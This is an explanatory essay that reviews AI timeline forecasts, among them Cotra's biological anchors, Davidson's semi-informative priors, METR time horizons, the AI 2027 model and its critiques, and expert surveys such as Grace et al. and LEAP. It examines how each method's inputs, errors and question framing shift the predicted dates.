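The best-known estimate of training computation comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she tried to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning a system powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. To do this, she estimated how many FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs) it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run of 2019 had used about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could measure the requirement for transformative AI, so she based her estimate on six biological quantities, which she called anchors.

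Two of Cotra's anchors are based on computation in human and animal brains. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the human brain's rate, about 10^15 FLOP per second, by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity at about age 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then raised the figure a thousandfold, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, because AI systems need far more practice than children do. For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. She treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm, which gives 10^25 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP.

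The other four anchors start from a neural network that performs ten times as much computation as a brain:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, about 10^16 FLOP. D is the number of data points it needs, which grows with the number of its parameters, or adjustable values. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience that make up one data point. A network that predicts the next word can learn something from about a second of text, while one that learns a new job might have to practice for months before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her sketches, raising the share of training data devoted to the shortest tasks from 20 to 80 percent cuts the average horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes.

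| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Data points of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Horizon of years, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Data points of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
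| Long horizon | Data points of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest. Nothing in biology shows which is right, so Cotra chose the weights in the last column by judgment. Her one piece of economic evidence was that some company would probably have trained such a system already if a little more than 10^23 FLOP were enough. She therefore cut off the low end of each distribution, which raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28. Otherwise she relied on what seemed plausible. She thought there was about an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say one-third. That person's median would be above the long-horizon anchor and thousands of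 times higher than hers.

### What happened to Cotra's date

Cotra converted a FLOP requirement into a year by forecasting the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 35 percent by 2036. She has since given 2031 or 2032 for a weaker milestone.

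Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70 percent a year. She lowered that rate because she thought narrow benchmarks would exaggerate progress toward a harder goal. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time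 on this input than on any other.

The dates depend heavily on how fast effective compute grows. In a simplified calculation, it starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate. At 3.6-fold a year, companies reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2041 and the evolution anchor in 2052. At 10.7-fold a year, they reach them in 2031 and 2037. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because she limited how far better algorithms could lower the requirement.) At the faster rate, companies would have passed the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, around 2025, and would reach the highest, the evolution anchor, less than thirteen years later. World growth has not jumped to 30 percent, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low.

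Alexander concludes that Cotra understood the problem well but got the wrong answer because of one bad estimate. He points to a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, which extended Cotra's method to include AI that speeds up its own development. It gave a median of 2043, but gives 2030 when measured growth rates replace the old assumptions. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors largely cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, though he admits this may have been luck.

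The corrected date of 2030 doesn't settle the dispute. Alexander finds it reassuring that 2030 matches what informed people now expect, but those people could be wrong too. The growth rates have now been measured, but nobody will know the true requirement until someone has built the system.

Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method, which is to find rough limits. Cotra thought it about 90 percent likely that the evolution amount of compute or less would be enough, and such a limit can be useful even if nobody trusts the median. But this is a limit on FLOP, so it limits the date only as long as effective compute keeps growing.

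### Priors from elapsed time

Before he extended Cotra's model, Davidson tried a method that needs no estimate of the brain. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much work researchers have put in and that they have not yet built AGI, by which Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

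The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. If each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start, then after n failures

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(n + 2).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years was

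65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80 percent,

which leaves 20 percent for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. It also depends on an arbitrary unit. If each month counts as a trial, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99 percent. His more general formula lets the forecaster start with a lower expectation:

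chance of success on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. If v stays at 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which gave a chance of AGI by 2036 of 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2 percent.

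Most of the judgment in Davidson's model goes into choosing the chance of success in the first year. To estimate it, he compared AGI with other difficult goals. He listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and eventually built, with a median time of 75 years. These suggested a first-year chance between 1/50 and 1/300, depending on how much he allowed for the failures missing from such a list. Well-known mathematical conjectures pointed to about 1/170. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

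The start date affects the forecast most when the initial estimate is optimistic. With a first-year chance of 1/50, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 12 percent if the count starts in 1956 and 19 percent if it starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable. With 1/300, the same change raises the probability only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally would then reduce the probability to 0.2 percent. But technology advanced much more slowly in the ancient world, and when Davidson weighted the years by their technological progress, the figure for 1/300 rose to 3.1 percent.

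Changing the unit of a trial has a larger effect. Davidson also defined a trial as a percentage increase, rather than a year, using either the total work of AI researchers or the computation behind the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so there would be many more trials between 2020 and 2036. The table gives his probabilities of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with the count starting in 2000 |
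|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these versions using weights he set by intuition, including 10 percent for AGI being impossible. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the method, argues that a "first trial" in AI research is not a clear-cut event and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials are a way to spread probability over time and don't have to be real. He also argues that his inputs matter far more than the formula. This answers the complaint about trials, but N, the most important input, still rests on loose comparisons.

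The method also leaves out how close researchers are to AGI, as Davidson acknowledges. If no system has met his definition in the six years since 2020, the calendar-year version with N at 300 gives a probability of 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6 percent, for AGI by 2036. That is lower than the 2020 figure, even though AI systems have improved greatly since then. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point that other evidence should revise, and that evidence now outweighs them.

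### Time horizons and the AI 2027 model

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, developed a measure of progress that forecasters could extrapolate directly. It timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024 and early 2025.

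If H₀ is the horizon now and T the doubling time, the horizon after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Going from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.4 doublings. Systems would get there in the second half of 2030 if each doubling takes seven months, or near the end of 2027 if each takes three and a half. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days and put month-long tasks four years away. It cautioned that the trend might not hold even that long, because growth in computing power would probably slow toward the end of the period, while horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

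A forecaster must also decide what horizon is long enough. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder can do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecasters set the required horizon at a month and a half, and another, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years. The two guesses differ by more than six doublings, which would take nearly four years at METR's long-run rate.

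That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed attack on the model. As titotal (2025) showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, one of its main growth curves reached infinity on a fixed date. The forecasters had given about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into

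4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The starting horizon hardly affects the model's forecast. Even if AI started out able to manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond, the model's date for a superhuman coder would still fall before the end of 2029. The forecasters also set the 10 percent figure without allowing for any uncertainty about it.

titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's eleven data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030 one had gone to infinity and the other had reached a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with an argument for why some data points deserved more attention than others, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

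The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 for finding errors and replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team accepted that the code contained a bug, which by itself had made the median nine months too early. Fixing all the problems found by titotal, another critic and the team itself moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The original median was 28 months after the model's release, and the corrections nearly doubled that interval.

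The team did not change its position on the shape of the curve. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially for such an AI to exist. It also argued that long tasks draw on the same planning skills, so a system able to do a thousand-year task would need little more to do a two-thousand-year one. These arguments support some acceleration, but they don't establish when it starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both.

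The disagreement was also about what a model is for. titotal wants a model to have firm theory or a good match with past data before anyone bases decisions on it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* finds that demand too strict in several places. The AI 2027 team agreed that many curves fit the data, but replied that people who choose a career or a policy are betting on some date anyway, and that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. A reader can accept this defense of modeling and still distrust a particular median, especially one that moved by more than two years when outsiders checked the code. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions examine influential AI forecasting models as critically as experts examine climate or economic ones.

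### Forecasts from coding speed and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the "Automated Coder", its newer milestone for the full automation of coding, will arrive. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons because they couldn't say what horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. They also disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upward, and small differences in this assumption led to very different dates.

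Their preferred replacement is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

months to full automation = doubling time × log₂[(final speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in mid-2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time and then all three together.

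| Inputs | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of 2x now, doubling in 5 months, 20x needed | 4.25 | 21 | Mid-2028 |
| 1.2x now instead of 2x | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| Doubling in 8 months instead of 5 | 4.25 | 34 | Mid-2029 |
| 32x needed instead of 20x | 5.0 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| All three changes | 7.3 | 58 | Mid-2031 |

The final threshold matters least, which is the main advantage over time horizons, but the present speed-up is surprisingly hard to measure. METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise, and so is his doubling time. The employees' answers had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies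 a doubling about every two months, but he used a longer time, partly because colleagues he trusts felt that progress was slower.

The second addition was revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieves an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding ability, since a company can also earn more by using more of its computers to serve customers.

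Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the uncertain inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Members also adjust the model's results. The full model gave Brendan Halstead, another member, a probability of 70 percent for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

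### The November 2026 forecasts

Less than three months later, the group published much earlier dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November, even with the inputs of the group's most bullish member.

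The new forecasts center on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human ones working without AI. Different methods give different dates:

- If research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, keeps improving in a straight line at its recent pace, the milestone arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation treats uncertainty.
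- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the full model that match the factor of 1.7 gives a median of February 2027.

Lifland and colleagues all conclude that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI, their expert-level threshold, arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. A 50 percent chance of TED-AI under that assumption falls to 35 percent overall if there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2027.

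The February 2027 figure deserves the least weight. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's estimate, and the forecasters don't know why the others missed it. They also say that they published quickly and may have made errors. The straight-line methods don't rely on those few simulations, and most of them still give 2027. But METR's estimate changed the group's minds more than any other evidence, and its range runs from a mild acceleration to a tripling.

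### Why these trends say little about 2045

A two-year forecast can be useful even if it gets the growth rate wrong. With a present speed-up of 2, the uplift model predicts that after 21 months coding will be about 19 times as fast if the doubling time is five months, and about 7 times as fast if it is eight. These outcomes are very different, but a company or government could prepare for both. By August 2045 the two results differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and even the lower one is a speed-up of several hundred million times, which has no practical meaning.

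The inputs can't keep growing at today's rates until 2045 either. Astral Codex Ten reports that the physical computing power used in training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. Nineteen more years of this would multiply it 37 billion times. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, the latest rate Kurzweil gives, it will improve only about 20,000-fold. The cost of a training run would therefore have to rise nearly two million times, and a run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than ten times the world's yearly output. The trend must slow well before 2045, but we can't tell when from data collected while growth was fast.

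If AI automates coding and then research by about 2028, the pace after that will depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, which can't be predicted from past trends in human-led research. If it doesn't, the trend will have failed, and the measurements behind it won't show how long the delay will last. Halstead's August figures leave a 20 percent chance that no Automated Coder exists by January 2035. The time horizons, coding speeds and revenues of 2026 don't indicate whether most of that 20 percent should go to 2036, to 2045 or to the years after 2100. To distribute it, a forecaster has to go back to judgments like Cotra's weights or Davidson's first-year chance.

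Short-term trends can still support a high probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2045, since anyone who gives it 80 percent by 2035 must give it at least 80 percent by 2045. That probability covers all the years up to 2045, and it gives no reason to expect a singularity in 2045 rather than in 2032 or 2070.

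## What do surveys of experts say, and how stable are the answers?

Cotra's weights, Davidson's first-year chance and the AI Futures Project's thresholds each came from one person or a small group. Surveys can collect direct estimates of the date from thousands of people. In October 2023, AI researchers' median estimates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, covering every task) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL, covering every occupation).

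### Who answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Fifteen percent responded, which is normal for so large a mailing, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it.

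A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce that risk, the team paid respondents and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Just 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate, and they expected HLMI earlier than those who took theirs in North America. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

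### From thousands of answers to one year

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the heights of all the curves at every year t:

F(t) = (1/N) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, and N is the number of respondents. The averaged curve F gives HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, and the published median is the year in which F reaches 50 percent. That year can differ from the middle respondent's own date. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5, 10 and 90 percent. The average is 35 percent, although two of the three think HLMI is very unlikely by then.

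In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data with different analysis choices. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't fit all three of a respondent's points exactly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. Using curves that fit exactly hardly changed the combined result.

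Other choices mattered much more. Adamczewski gave the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight and took the median probability for each year instead of the average. This moved the even-chance year to 2073, with a 20 percent chance by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, so the result mainly shows how far an analyst's choices can move the date. He is much more confident that analysts should show the range of opinion. In his pooled data, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter above 60 percent.

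The original charts also include a narrow 95 percent confidence interval, which is easy to misread. It shows how precisely the survey measures researchers' average opinion, and with thousands of respondents it can be narrow even when they disagree widely.

### Every task or every occupation

Since a job consists of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents' combined forecast for it was 69 years later. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which has exceeded sixty years in all three rounds they report.

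They mention two differences between the questions that might contribute to the gap. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The FAOL respondents first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation just before giving a date could plausibly make the date later.

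Respondents may give different dates for "every task" and "every occupation" partly because they read "every" differently in the two phrases. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, but an even chance of 99 percent only within 50 years. If the last few percent take that long, a respondent who reads "every task" as "nearly every task" but takes "every occupation" literally could give dates decades apart without being confused.

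The gap also appears before the final stages. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of HLMI within ten years was 10 percent, according to Adamczewski. The median estimate of the chance that AI researchers' work could be automated by 2033 was 5 percent, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Machines that could do every task could also do that job, so a person with consistent beliefs wouldn't give HLMI the higher probability.

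The 69-year gap matters in any argument that compares Kurzweil's dates with what "experts expect". The HLMI figure puts human-level AI two years after his singularity, while the FAOL figure puts it 71 years after. Most readers see only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The survey's organizers, AI Impacts, have contributed to this habit. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), their first announcement of the previous round, left the FAOL answers out of its headline date and described that choice as biased.

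The instruction about disruption also limits what the HLMI date can be used for. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If governments did this, HLMI could arrive much later without proving the 2023 respondents wrong, because their answers assumed that research would continue.

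### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach a fixed probability, such as 50 percent. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years, such as 20. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both kinds of question.

The two groups gave quite different answers. The first group was asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of HLMI, and the median answer was 20. The second was asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. Its median answer was 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent only at 40 years. The averaged curves reach 50 percent by 2040 for the first group and by 2057 for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

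The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. This may be because people who see "10 years" and "20 years" consider how little might change in that time, while people who see "50 percent" start by imagining that the event happens. The researchers were assigned to the groups at random, so differences in expertise can't explain a 17-year gap. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing usually shifts answers by ten to fifteen years within one definition.

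### The LEAP panel's question about AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

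- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did. The median expert put the probability at 80 percent. If it happens before 2100, the experts' median forecast was a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters also put the probability at 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

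It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But the 2050 figure leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall probability:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

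The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The median probability and the median years may come from different panelists, so the result may not match any one panelist's views, but the correction is too large to ignore.

The question also concerns when panelists agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it arrives. Huang and Legg disagreed in September 2026 about whether AGI had already arrived, so a capable system could exist for years before most of a panel accepted it. Panelists might also agree too soon. A vote does have a practical advantage, because somebody has to decide when the definition has been met. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay that grades milestone forecasts from the AI researcher surveys, calls it "hard and subjective" to establish when AI first achieved something, and those milestones are far narrower than AGI.

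The wording of the definition is also not entirely consistent. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a much higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text. Anyone quoting the 2050 date should use the main definition.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

An earlier LEAP question, from the first wave in the summer of 2025, also asked panelists to predict the panel's opinion. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute at first wrongly reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

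Critics, including titotal, who had examined the AI 2027 model, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may think that candidate almost certain to win. Similarly, a panelist could be sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and that most would choose something slower. By early December 2025 the institute had accepted the point and changed its report, which now describes the figure as the share of panelists expected to choose that scenario. The later AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

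A second criticism was that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option. In that scenario, AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. A critic had called the same description nearly AGI. If informed readers disagree that much about what AI can do today, some of their disagreement about dates must come from that.

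### How far the dates have moved

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round of the researcher survey, which was sent to 1,634 authors. Later rounds used almost the same questions, so the results can be compared.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, even chance | FAOL, even chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
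| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier over the same periods. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the added venues don't explain the shift.

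Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. Compared with 2016, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier. Researchers seem to expect HLMI much sooner than they did before, without a matching change in their expectations for the steps toward it. Those views are compatible if researchers now expect AI progress to speed up later on, but the pattern also suggests that the mood of the year affects long-range answers more than short-range ones.

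In 2024, the survey team collected a newer round of answers from 1,580 researchers. The title of the results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests another move toward earlier dates, though the answers are already two years old.

In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, LEAP asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. Fifteen percent of the participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11 percent lowered it by as much.

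Even the spring 2026 answers came before the METR estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also finds many skeptics. These people follow the subject closely and publish their views, so they probably react faster than a typical LEAP panelist.

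### Why experts disagree

Differences in definition explain some of the spread, but not all of it. LEAP's threshold is easier to meet than HLMI in several ways: it leaves out physical work, requires only 90 percent of the tasks in each occupation and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, when most published forecasts had moved earlier. If definitions were the main cause of the spread, LEAP's date should be well before 2047, but the overall chance reaches 50 percent about a decade after 2047. This may be partly because a majority has to agree, and partly because LEAP's experts did not have to assume uninterrupted research.

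The choice of respondents also affects the answers. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 had 170 participants. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of them came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who work on AGI may be inclined to expect it soon, and they were also the most eager to reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference people attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast, and that those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

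The evidence is mixed on whether experts' views differ by profession. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories. In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could easily have missed a divide between those companies and everyone else.

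In the 2023 survey, hundreds of people from the same population answered exactly the same question, and their answers still varied widely. Among those who named a year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, the middle 70 percent of answers ran from 2030 to 2073, or 7 to 50 years after the survey.

| What differs | What stays the same | Difference in the even-chance year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | The survey and its population | 69 years |
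| Fixed probabilities or fixed years | HLMI definition, same survey | 17 years |
| 2022 or 2023 | HLMI definition and wording | 13 years |
| The individual respondent | HLMI definition and a fixed probability | 43 years across the middle 70 percent |

Even when the definition and framing are fixed, AI researchers disagree by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe the same kind of disagreement within organizations, where people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data. More careful wording would remove some confusion, but it would not remove this disagreement.

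### The case for asking anyway

Surveys have advantages over a single forecaster's date. Respondents state how uncertain they are, and readers can see how widely they disagree. Repeating a question with the same wording also lets researchers measure changes of opinion. The 2023 shift toward earlier dates is fairly robust, since even the framing that gave the later date put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The framing effects are known only because Grace and colleagues tested for them by randomly varying the wording, and nobody has run a similar test on Kurzweil's prediction of 2045.

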